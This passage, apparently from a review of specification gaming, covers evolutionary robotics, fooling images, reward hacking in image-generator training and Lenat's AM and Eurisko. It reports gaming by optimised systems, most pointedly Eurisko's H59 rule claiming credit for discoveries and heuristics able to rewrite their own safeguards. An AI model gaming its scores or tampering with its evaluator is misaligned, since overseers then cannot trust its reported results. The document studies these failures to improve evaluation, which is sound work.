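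In each case, the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour, and eventually obtained working programs. GenProg's wider record is better than these anecdotes suggest. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. That figure relies on tests, so it may include programs that pass without being correct. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) value GenProg mainly as proof that a computer can automatically generate useful repairs for non-trivial bugs.

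Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jumped, but some scored well without jumping, even after he changed how he measured it. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

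Both measures rewarded a tall body, the first directly and the second through the somersault. If Krcah had measured the lowest point of the whole body at each moment, the tower would have scored zero and the somersault very little, though evolution might have found some other loophole. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third measure. They advise experimenters to look at their evolved solutions regularly, which is how Krcah discovered the somersault. This would have helped Ofria less, because his organisms behaved harmlessly whenever he tested them.

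William Punch and a group of physicists searched for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow spheres known as buckyballs, using the physicists' well-vetted energy model as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, to which the model assigned a very low energy. The physicists had presumably never needed to apply the model to such an arrangement. They changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping, but the next search found arrangements that had excellent energies and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration without having found an adequate measure.

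## Walking robots and robot arms: unexpected behaviours in a map of gaits

Two robots in the 2018 collection, the six-legged walker and the arm with the disabled gripper, managed without a body part that their designers had thought essential.

### The six-legged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted a robot that could keep walking after being damaged, without first diagnosing what had broken. They collected thousands of different gaits in simulation beforehand, so that a damaged robot could search them for one that still worked.

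The robot has six legs with three motors each. A gait consists of 36 numbers, which set how far, when and for how long the joints swing. Each number can take 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits. The behaviour descriptor reduces each gait to six numbers, the share of time each foot touches the ground. The program sorts each share into one of five levels (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent), so the map has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The quality score is the distance the robot travels forward in five seconds.

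MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found in each cell, ran for 40 million simulated trials, or about two weeks on a 16-core computer. Each finished map held about 13,000 gaits. When Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random sampling over 20 million trials, MAP-Elites filled 83 per cent of the cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random sampling filled 55 per cent with gaits averaging 0.06.

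When the physical robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result. It then adjusts its predictions for similar gaits and picks the next one to try, favouring gaits with high predicted speeds and, to a lesser degree, those with uncertain predictions. It stops when a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicts for any gait in the map. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

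| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait chosen from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

When the robot was damaged, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, and 95% of runs finished within 134 seconds.

### Walking on elbows

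One cell of the map is for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet ever touches the ground. The team assumed that no gait could fill it, but they found one. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues list this gait among the valid solutions. The task was to find the fastest gait for every combination of foot contacts, and the robot moved forward without using its feet. Such a gait might help a robot that had lost all its feet.

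It also looks like a loophole, because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial. The researchers did this to measure the steady gait and not the starting position, but it also gave the robot time to turn over without any foot contact being counted. The omission may not have mattered much, because if the program rounded contact times to the nearest level, any total below about 0.6 seconds (12.5 per cent of a five-second trial) would have counted as zero anyway.

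The descriptor is a more serious problem. Cully and colleagues introduce foot contact to describe how much a gait involves each leg. The elbow gait relies on the legs but has the same descriptor as a gait that does not use them. An engineer who took the map literally might choose the elbow gait for a robot whose leg motors had failed, and the robot would not move.

The elbow gait still seems a valid discovery for damage recovery, because the robot tests a gait before relying on it and drops it if it fails. Recovery also did not depend on this descriptor, since Cully and colleagues got similar results in simulation when they drew six descriptors at random from a list of 63. But if an engineer had used zero foot contact as a safety check that the robot was lying still, the same gait would have been an exploit.

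### The disabled gripper

Lehman and colleagues recount that Ecarlat and colleagues made a similar assumption about a robot arm. Ecarlat's team used MAP-Elites to collect controllers that moved a small box to as many places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box around clumsily.

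MAP-Elites found a way to grasp the box anyway. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers open around the box, and they held it firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

Disabling the gripper stopped it from opening its own fingers, but an outside force could still open them. Removing an ability does not remove every behaviour that depended on it, because the search may find another way to produce the same effect. In an earlier case from the same collection, a bug disabled the main motor of a simulated arm called OSCAR-6. Evolution took five times as long, but the arm still reached its targets. It turned its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

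These are anecdotes, and nobody recorded how often disabling a part works as intended. The damage experiments give a rough idea, since damage also restricts what a robot can do, though nobody chose the restriction. With one or two legs out of use, the six-legged robot was between about a third and a half slower than when undamaged. Cully and colleagues also damaged an eight-jointed arm in 14 ways and had it reach for a bin, with 15 runs for each kind of damage. The arm succeeded in every run for 12 kinds of damage, and in 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two, where the positions that would have worked lay outside the map.

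The restrictions therefore made the robots slower or less reliable but seldom stopped them. The figures probably overstate how well an ordinary system would cope, because the researchers built these maps to help robots recover. Large archives may also be hard to restrict because a restriction that disables one cluster of controllers may leave others working. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) reran the six-legged task and found that the best controllers seemed to fall into several separate clusters.

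An engineer who needs to prevent an outcome can test for it directly. For example, a rule that rejected any trial in which the box left the table would have excluded lifting with a working gripper, a forced one or a method nobody had thought of. The rule would still have allowed the arm to grip the box and drag it along the table.

### Why archives collect lucky results

In the cases so far, the score accurately recorded what happened in the trial, but often it does not. A sensor may misread a robot's speed, or the robot may start from a slightly different position each time. MAP-Elites usually tests a solution once and replaces it only when another scores higher, so a mediocre controller that gets one lucky score can stay in its cell indefinitely.

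A short calculation gives the size of this bias. Suppose n controllers with the same true speed compete for one cell, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ.

1. The chance that an error exceeds a × σ falls roughly in proportion to e^(−a²/2).
2. Among n measurements, the expected number of errors above that level is therefore roughly n × e^(−a²/2).
3. The largest error lies near the level at which this number equals 1.
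4. Solving n × e^(−a²/2) = 1 gives a = √(2 ln n), so the winning score exceeds the true speed by about σ√(2 ln n).

This formula is an approximation for large n and overestimates the excess for small n. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the expected excess for four candidates is 1.03σ, while the formula gives 1.67σ. The table applies both to an invented cell in which every controller walks at 0.20 metres per second and σ is 0.05.

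| Controllers tested | Excess by the formula | Expected excess | Average recorded speed of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67σ | 1.03σ | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.35σ | 1.77σ | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ | 0.36 |

After 1,000 tests, the archive lists a gait at 0.36 that really walks at 0.20. This false record also keeps better gaits out. A controller that really walks at 0.30 has to beat the record in a single noisy measurement, and its chance of doing so falls as the search runs, from about 30 per cent after 100 tests to 11 per cent after 1,000.

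Noise in the descriptor can put a gait in the wrong cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor records only three. Its gait enters the cell for three-legged gaits and displaces the real ones because it is faster. The archive still appears to contain a three-legged gait, but a robot that had lost a leg could not use it. Erratic controllers also gain an advantage, because they land in different cells on different trials and so have more chances to survive.

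### How large the effect is, and what reduces it

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the problem on four simulated tasks, one with an arm and three with walking robots. They retested every solution in each finished archive 512 times and used the median results to rescore the solutions and place them in a new archive. The gap between the two archives' total scores shows how much of the apparent quality was due to luck or misplacement.

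Plain MAP-Elites consistently had the largest gap of the methods compared. On the Walker task, its corrected archive was worse than one filled with randomly generated controllers. MAP-Elites keeps producing variants of stored solutions, so it tests similar controllers repeatedly until one gets a lucky score. Random generation does this less.

One way to reduce the bias is to test every candidate several times and use the average. Averaging 16 independent measurements cuts both σ and the bias to a quarter, but the search can try far fewer candidates because each one takes 16 trials. Flageat and Cully found that this method did worse than plain MAP-Elites when the number of trials per generation was small. They suggest that averaging also rejects stepping stones. An early controller that walks only on some attempts has a poor average, although its descendants might walk reliably.

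Other methods admit candidates after one or two tests and reconsider them later. Deep-Grid keeps several solutions in each cell and lets any new solution replace one of them, even if the new one scores lower, so a solution that scored well by luck does not stay permanently. It gave the best overall results on three of the four tasks but performed poorly on the hardest, a four-legged robot called Ant. Retesting the whole archive in every generation worked much better on Ant, but this is only possible when the number of trials per generation exceeds the number of stored solutions.

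Extract-ME, a 2025 method from Flageat and colleagues, uses a quarter of its trials to retest stored solutions. It takes some out of the archive, tests them again and puts them back according to all their results so far. Each cell holds up to eight solutions, so if retesting shows that the top one scored well by luck, the next best can replace it. With the same total number of trials, Extract-ME matched or beat the best competing method on every task tested. Adding the same procedure to another widely used quality-diversity algorithm improved its corrected archives on all three tasks tested. The evidence comes from simulated benchmarks, but it is fairly strong that regular retesting is worth the extra trials when scores are noisy.

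Hu and Tang found the same bias outside robotics. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results over whole runs.

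Correcting the score by formula can go too far. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that some corrections make the winner look worse than it is, especially when the candidates are nearly equal.

Retesting filters out lucky scores but not exploits. Sims's creatures that toppled instead of walking would have toppled again in the next trial and earned much the same score. Averaging can also favour a dangerous gait, since one that is usually very fast but sometimes makes the robot fall may have a better average score than a slower, steadier one. Some of the methods that Flageat and colleagues survey therefore rank solutions by consistency as well as by average score, and the user has to decide how much speed to give up for consistency.

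### From simulation to the real robot

A simulator's errors affect selection much as noise does, since the gaits it overrates tend to be kept as the best in their cells. But retesting a gait in a deterministic simulator doesn't correct the error, because the score is the same every time.

In extreme cases, evolution produces movement that depends entirely on simulator errors and that no real robot could reproduce. Lehman and colleagues describe swimming creatures that twitched small body parts quickly. The twitching made errors build up in the simulator's step-by-step calculation of motion, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. In another project, the simulator used coarser time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Tiny creatures evolved that sank slightly into the ground between steps and vibrated across the floor as the simulator pushed them back out.

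The loss was smaller for the six-legged robot. The best gait in simulation reached 0.40 metres per second, and the undamaged physical robot reached a median of 0.32. The 20 per cent difference is only a rough guide because the figures describe different gaits. The undamaged robot also needed a median of three trials, although one would have been enough if the gait ranked first in simulation had performed as predicted.

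Cully and colleagues treated simulated scores as predictions to check. The predictions were still useful. In simulated tests with a missing leg, the robot reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials when it started with the map's scores, and 0.20 when it had the same gaits without the scores.

Filters applied in simulation have the same weakness as the scores. For the arm, the researchers excluded from the map any position in which the arm would hit itself. This made collisions during recovery much less likely, but the check assumed an undamaged arm. A position that is safe when every joint works may cause a collision when one of them sticks at 45 degrees.

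The evaluator can also change between simulation and reality. A simulator can calculate exactly how far a robot has moved, but the physical six-legged robot estimated its progress with a camera mounted on top. When damage made it flip over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero. This removed the largest errors, but a false reading of 1.5 metres would still have counted as a fast gait. The cutoff would also have given a score of zero to any real gait faster than the best in simulation, which was 0.40 metres per second, or two metres in five seconds.

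## Evolved images: a trained classifier as the fixed judge

In most of the cases so far, engineers wrote the score as a formula, such as the distance a robot walked. Nobody has a simple formula for whether a picture looks like a starfish. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a trained image classifier as the evaluator instead. They hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but many of the results were patterns or static that people could not recognise, even though the classifier labelled them with near certainty. The classifiers in these experiments, from 2014 and 2015, are long out of date, but researchers have since fooled newer ones in the same way.

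### How the search worked

The main classifier was AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including starfish, baseballs and many breeds of dog. For each image, AlexNet gives a confidence for every class, and the confidences add up to 100 per cent.

MAP-Elites kept one image per class. It stored each mutant in every class where AlexNet gave it a higher confidence than the current occupant. One mutant could therefore take over several cells at once, unlike in the robot grids described earlier. AlexNet both defined the cells and scored the images in them, two jobs that engineers usually keep separate, so the search had no independent measure that could expose the classifier's mistakes.

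Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. A pixel-based genome lists the colour values of every pixel and starts as random noise. A pattern-based genome is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Picbreeder used the pattern-based encoding, and its users had bred many recognisable pictures. AlexNet's labels for these pictures often matched the names users had given them, so the search could in principle have found images that both people and the classifier recognised.

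The researchers ran the same test on LeNet, a smaller network that reads handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixel-based | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Pattern-based | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pixel-based | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pattern-based | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet classified many of the pattern-based images with 99.99 per cent confidence, and even the pixel-based search produced images that passed 99 per cent for 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own judgement that people would not recognise the images, and report no formal test with viewers.

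A stricter cutoff would not have helped much. AlexNet's median confidence for real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7 per cent. A cutoff at that level would reject half of those photographs and still accept at least half of the pattern-based images.

### Why the classifier gave confident answers

Some of the images make sense once the viewer knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier estimates p(y|X), the probability of label y given image X, so it only has to learn the features that separate one class from the others, not the whole appearance of a starfish.

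A classifier can therefore be highly confident about images far from its training data. Suppose one tells starfish from dolphins by the amount of orange in the picture, x, and its confidence in "starfish" is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A typical photograph of a starfish, with x = 3, gets 95 per cent. A plain orange sheet, with x = 10, gets 99.995 per cent. No training photograph looked like the sheet, so training never corrected the classifier's output for it. When images have thousands of pixels, the possible images that a classifier assigns to a class can vastly outnumber the real photographs among them.

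Two other observations fit this account. Many evolved images repeat one element, such as the buttons of a remote control, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. AlexNet apparently treated extra copies as extra evidence, even though a real remote control has a limited number of buttons. Evolution also did worse on cats and dogs, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. To score highly as a Japanese spaniel, an image must not also resemble a Blenheim spaniel, because AlexNet's confidences across all classes add up to 100 per cent. But ImageNet also has more pictures of cats and dogs than of most other things, so AlexNet may simply have learned them better.

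If the account is right, a model that also estimated p(X), the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence when an image is unlike any photograph. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this because such models could not yet handle ImageNet. They call the account their leading hypothesis, and Clune later told Nautilus that he doubted anyone understood the cause very well.

### Ensembles and retraining

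One possible remedy is to use several classifiers, since a flaw in one may be absent from another. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against GoogLeNet, AlexNet, which has a different design, gave the same label to only 20.7 per cent of them. They then evolved images against the average confidence of three networks. Within 4,000 generations, the search found images whose average confidence was at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average that high requires at least 70 per cent from every network, so these images fooled all three.

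The ensemble made the search harder, with a median of 65.2 per cent. Two of its three networks were nearly identical in design, and a more varied group might have done better. But once all the classifiers are part of the score, the search favours images that exploit the flaws the classifiers share.

Another remedy is to train a new classifier on data that includes the fooling images. For digits, the researchers added 6,000 of these images as an eleventh class, then evolved new images against the resulting network. They repeated the process, adding 1,000 images each time, until they had 15 networks. Median confidence in the evolved images dropped to 73 per cent for the fourth network and 76 per cent for the seventh, but each time it recovered to more than 97 per cent in the next round. For the last network it was 99.15 per cent.

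Retraining worked much better for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a new class, about seven times the size of an ordinary ImageNet class, and trained a second network. Median confidence for new pattern-based images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, and the network classified ordinary photographs as well as before. But it also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images to the new class. It had learned to detect the generator's style, so as a filter it would have rejected those 45 images along with the exploits.

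The improvement may also depend on how thoroughly the network is retrained. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) retrained only the final layer of AlexNet on 10,000 fooling images. Median confidence for pattern-based images fell only from 91 to 84 per cent. With ResNet-50, a later network, median confidence rose from 52 to 60 per cent for pattern-based images but fell from 80 to 3 per cent for pixel-based ones.

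Designers can also restrict the generator. Cully and Demiris (2018), in *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors*, had a simulated robot arm draw digits by combining lines and arcs that it had already learned to draw. A network trained on handwritten digits scored the drawings, and Cully and Demiris report that the restriction made the drawings less likely to fool it. Lines and arcs suit digits because people write digits with similar strokes. A restriction that doesn't match the task may not help. For example, pattern-based genomes are more restricted than pixel-based ones but fooled AlexNet more often.

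### The Innovation Engine and the art exhibition

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also used this method to make pictures on purpose. They called the combination of a diversity-seeking algorithm and a trained network an Innovation Engine. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) describes the first version, which used the same pattern-based images and 1,000 classes, with classifier confidence as the score. Many of its images resembled creative depictions of real objects.

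The researchers submitted images to a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5 per cent of submissions. The jury accepted them and gave them an award. Lehman, Risi and Clune credit this success to the Innovation Engine, while Nguyen and colleagues describe the exhibited pictures as fooling images. Both can be right, because an image that does not look like a starfish can still be good art. The award is weak evidence of how good the filter was, since the researchers chose which images to submit and the jury did not ask whether they resembled their labels.

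Lehman, Risi and Clune tested resemblance more directly with coloured 3D objects. Their program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidences together. Five views at 100 per cent and one at 10 per cent give a product of 10 per cent, so an object scored highly only if the classifier was confident from every angle. In each of 20 questions, they asked 23 people to rank three objects by resemblance to a named class. The classifier had assigned that class high confidence for one object and moderate confidence for another, while the third had evolved for a different class. People ranked the first two significantly higher than the third, which never came first overall in any question.

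High confidence was therefore associated with some visible resemblance to the class. But the participants knew the class name, and the questions covered only classes for which evolution had produced high-confidence objects. Asking people to name the objects unprompted would be a harder test. Lehman, Risi and Clune also note that the system's criterion for what is interesting is fixed, and suggest that networks trained without labels might let it change.

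The Innovation Engine was an attempt to automate the work of Picbreeder's users. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes another attempt, in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, chose the images. The models found some novel pictures, but their archives looked less diverse and less refined than the human one.

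### Newer classifiers and image encoders

Gupta, Adami and Dolson reran the 2014 experiment on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which uses the same transformer design as most language models. They also tried SPOOF, a simpler search that starts with a black image, changes one colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the network's confidence. The table gives median confidences.

| Classifier | Pattern-based, original length | Pixel-based, original length | Pixel-based, longer search | SPOOF |
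|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% | 26% | 99.9% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

AlexNet seemed to resist pixel-based images in 2014 mostly because the search was short. The original search tested about 8,000 images per class, and a longer one tested 50,000, so a filter that works in a short search may fail in a longer one. The newest of the three networks was also the easiest to fool with pixel-based images and with SPOOF, which changed less than 4 per cent of its blank canvas.

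*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar search to two kinds of image encoder newer than ViT-B/16, which measure how similar an image is to a caption or to other images. Starting from a white image and changing about 0.3 per cent of its colour values, the search got OpenCLIP to rank the intended caption first among 1,000 in 94.1 per cent of cases. On average, OpenCLIP gave the nearly blank images higher scores for matching their captions than it gave real photographs. With DINOv3, an encoder released in 2025, the search succeeded in 96.5 per cent of cases for a smaller version, 85.8 per cent for a mid-sized one and 72.5 per cent for a larger one, so larger versions seem somewhat more resistant to the search.

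These images are fragile. Images made for OpenCLIP ranked first only 0.6 per cent of the time with DINOv3, and mild compression or cropping sharply reduced their effect. *FoCLIP* (2025) found a similar weakness in images altered to match a caption. Converting them to greyscale lowered their scores by an average of 63.2 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for unaltered images, and a detector based on this difference was 91 per cent accurate. Such checks take little compute, but if the score included them, the search could select images that pass. Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops of each pixel-based image, and some images still scored above 99 per cent.

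### Models of human preference

Developers also use learned judges to train image generators. They show people pairs of images, train a model to predict which one people prefer, and adjust the generator to raise the model's score. This is reinforcement learning and keeps no archive of varied solutions, but it similarly optimises images against the judge's score. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that with one such judge, HPSv2, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed after about 160 training steps, with severely oversaturated colours.

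Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found distorted objects and duplicated limbs under every judge they trained with, including judges that check whether an image matches its prompt. They also gave eight existing judges 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one visibly flawed one. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. The best judge reached 68 per cent accuracy, counting ties as half correct.

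Combining a preference judge with a prompt-matching one helped only partly. Hong and colleagues then built a judge for visual flaws, using about 200 example images, and it reached 80 per cent. They checked the effect with GPT-4o, which took no part in the training. Training on HPS alone raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45 for a small generator but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 for a larger one. Adding the flaw judge brought the ratings to 0.58 and 0.66 respectively. Ratings for beauty fell somewhat, which they attribute to less exaggerated colour.

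Better judges and training methods can also reduce the problem. *HPSv3* (2025) reports less reward hacking with a newer preference model, and *Pref-GRPO* avoided the collapse by having the judge compare images in pairs instead of scoring each one. But *DiT-Reward* (2026), which builds its judge from the internal representations of an image generator, still found exploits after about 1,000 training steps. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and invented details accumulated. This result does not test the 2014 proposal to discount improbable images, because the judge predicts human preferences, not the probability of an image.

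## Measures of interest: from Eurisko's worth scores to language-model judges

The Innovation Engine scored pictures by a classifier's confidence, whereas Picbreeder's users picked the pictures that interested them. Researchers have tried to build measures of interest into programs since the 1970s, first with hand-written rules, then with formulas for novelty or learning, and more recently by asking a language model. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote two of the earliest such programs, AM and Eurisko, at Stanford University. They ran into some of the same problems as novelty search, although they are not examples of it because they have no behaviour descriptor and measure no distances.

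### How AM rated mathematical ideas

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that invents mathematical concepts. The program started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most of the slots were empty. AM kept a list of tasks, such as filling one slot of one concept, with the reasons for doing each. It rated the tasks by those reasons and always worked on the highest-rated one.

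Each concept also had a worth number, which declined slowly and rose whenever AM found something interesting about the concept. If the number fell below a threshold and the computer ran out of memory, AM deleted the concept. AM had very few rules for judging a concept dull, so most bad ideas simply ranked below better ones.

AM's best-known run went from sets to prime numbers. Lenat describes parts of the route, and Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, who partly rebuilt the program at MIT, fills in others:

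1. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic recommends loosening any test that ten times as many things fail as pass. The looser test asked only whether two collections had the same length.
2. Another heuristic made collections of the same length identical by replacing every element with the same symbol. Three copies of the symbol then stood for three, and Lenat named these objects "numbers".
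3. AM derived multiplication from operations on collections, and then inverted it to get the divisors of a number.
4. A heuristic about extreme cases suggested looking at numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes, and at numbers with very many.
5. AM restricted addition to primes and compared the sums with the even numbers. This led it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

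AM also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation, although it could not prove anything. It found no new mathematics on its own.

Lenat counted about sixty of AM's concepts as losers. One tested whether two objects were equal and put the answer, true or false, into a set. AM spent an average of 1.5 tasks on each loser and about twice as many on each winner, and the losers had much lower worth numbers. Lenat concluded that AM rated its concepts quite well, but he had sorted them into winners and losers himself. The ratings were also sometimes wrong. AM rated the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way as promising, and Lenat had hopes for them too, but nothing came of them.

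In one experiment, Lenat gave every concept the same starting worth. AM did noticeably worse but still worked, so its results did not depend on finely tuned scores. But removing one concept, equality, stopped it from discovering numbers.

### Why AM stalled

AM eventually stopped producing good concepts, and Lenat explains why in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program's successor. AM searched among short programs in the language Lisp, each of which tested whether something was an example of a concept, rather than among mathematical ideas themselves. Small changes to these programs often produced sensible concepts because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to them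 seldom produced anything useful.

Haase blames some of AM's heuristics. The one that produced numbers could recognise only a few kinds of similarity between lists, which Lenat had built in, and the numbers it produced had no structure for it to work on again. AM used this heuristic once. Haase argues that a discovery program will get stuck unless it can use its own discoveries to make further ones.

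Neither account describes an exploit. AM could rank its concepts by their worth numbers, but by then few were good enough to keep. AM used the same heuristics to propose concepts and to judge them, so a gap in the heuristics limited both.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) doubted that anyone could learn much from AM as Lenat had described it. They used it to illustrate a wider fault in artificial intelligence research, which relied on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was often unclear. They wrote that AM performed impressively but that its techniques were "somewhat obscure". This makes it hard for other researchers to build on the work.

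Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They maintain that AM's power came from its heuristics, and that its main limitation was its inability to find new ones for the fields it opened up. They also concede that the way AM represented its concepts played a crucial part, which raises the question of where those concepts got their meaning. Numbers got some of theirs from Lenat, who recognised the rows of identical symbols as numbers and named them.

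The reply offers a theory of AM's success, but the theory was hard to test on AM because Lenat had combined many of the heuristics into large pieces of code and could not easily trace what each one contributed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a successful demonstration but a methodological failure, because nobody had run the follow-up studies that would explain its results. According to LessWrong, the source code of both programs has turned up in Stanford's archives, so researchers may now be able to check some of these claims.

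### Eurisko and the rule that claimed credit

Lenat designed Eurisko to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. It stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so one heuristic could examine, change or create another. Each had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been to the program.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what it was doing so well. When they monitored it, they found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 had discovered nothing, but Eurisko rated heuristics partly by the discoveries credited to them.

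Ofria's organisms could only respond to their test, but Eurisko's heuristics could rewrite the records and even the code used to compute their scores. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics could also change any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where the heuristics could not modify it.

Protecting the evaluator stops a heuristic from altering it, but doesn't fix flaws in the measure itself. For example, a heuristic could still earn a high worth by producing many trivial conjectures, without altering the protected code. Lenat gives no figures for how well the protection worked.

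In another case, Eurisko created a heuristic under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first. Lenat calls this lucky. If the program had deleted the others first, it might have lost much of what it had learned.

Eurisko had its greatest success in tournaments of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko designed a fleet of 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had found, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

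Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit removed one person and left enough to run the ship. This was a valid solution for Lenat's purpose, which was to win the tournament, though as naval engineering it is an exploit.

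Lenat went through Eurisko's results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the tournament win and the program with 40 per cent. The win is therefore weak evidence of how well Eurisko's worth scores would have guided the search without him.

### Random noise and trivial variants

Later researchers tried simpler measures of interest that needed no list of heuristics. One rewards an agent for observations it predicts badly, on the reasoning that it can learn from them. This leads to the noisy-TV problem. If the agent's surroundings include a television showing random static, the agent can get the most reward by watching it forever.

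Suppose an agent's reward is its prediction error, measured in bits. When the agent explores a new room, its error falls towards zero as it learns the layout. But its error on each toss of a fair coin stays at one bit, however many tosses it has seen. Once the agent has learned the rooms, it gets more reward from watching the coin than from exploring them.

Novelty search can have the same problem if the descriptor includes the noise. If the descriptor is the image on the screen, almost every new frame of static is far from everything in the archive, because two random black-and-white images of 10,000 pixels differ in about 5,000 of them. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible frames, the archive never fills up. The robots that left the open maze had a similar source of easy novelty.

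Measures of regret, the gap between the best result so far and the average result, can fail in this way too. If a task is to guess a coin toss, with 1 point for a correct guess, the best result is 1 and the average is 0.5. The regret stays at 0.5, which suggests room for improvement where there is none.

The definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues use includes the novelty condition described earlier, but also requires that an observer who has seen more of the system's past output be better at predicting what comes later. This second condition rules out the television, because watching more static does not help anyone predict the next frame.

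Learning progress applies a similar idea to the choice of tasks by measuring how much an agent's performance has recently changed. The agent never gets better at guessing the coin, so its learning progress there is zero apart from chance fluctuations. Tasks that are impossible or already mastered also score about zero, so the high scores go to tasks the agent is currently learning.

But many learnable tasks are not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. There are endless arrangements, and each takes a little practice, so each shows some learning progress. Learning progress alone gives no reason to value the thousandth arrangement less than the first.

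### How OMNI combines two measures

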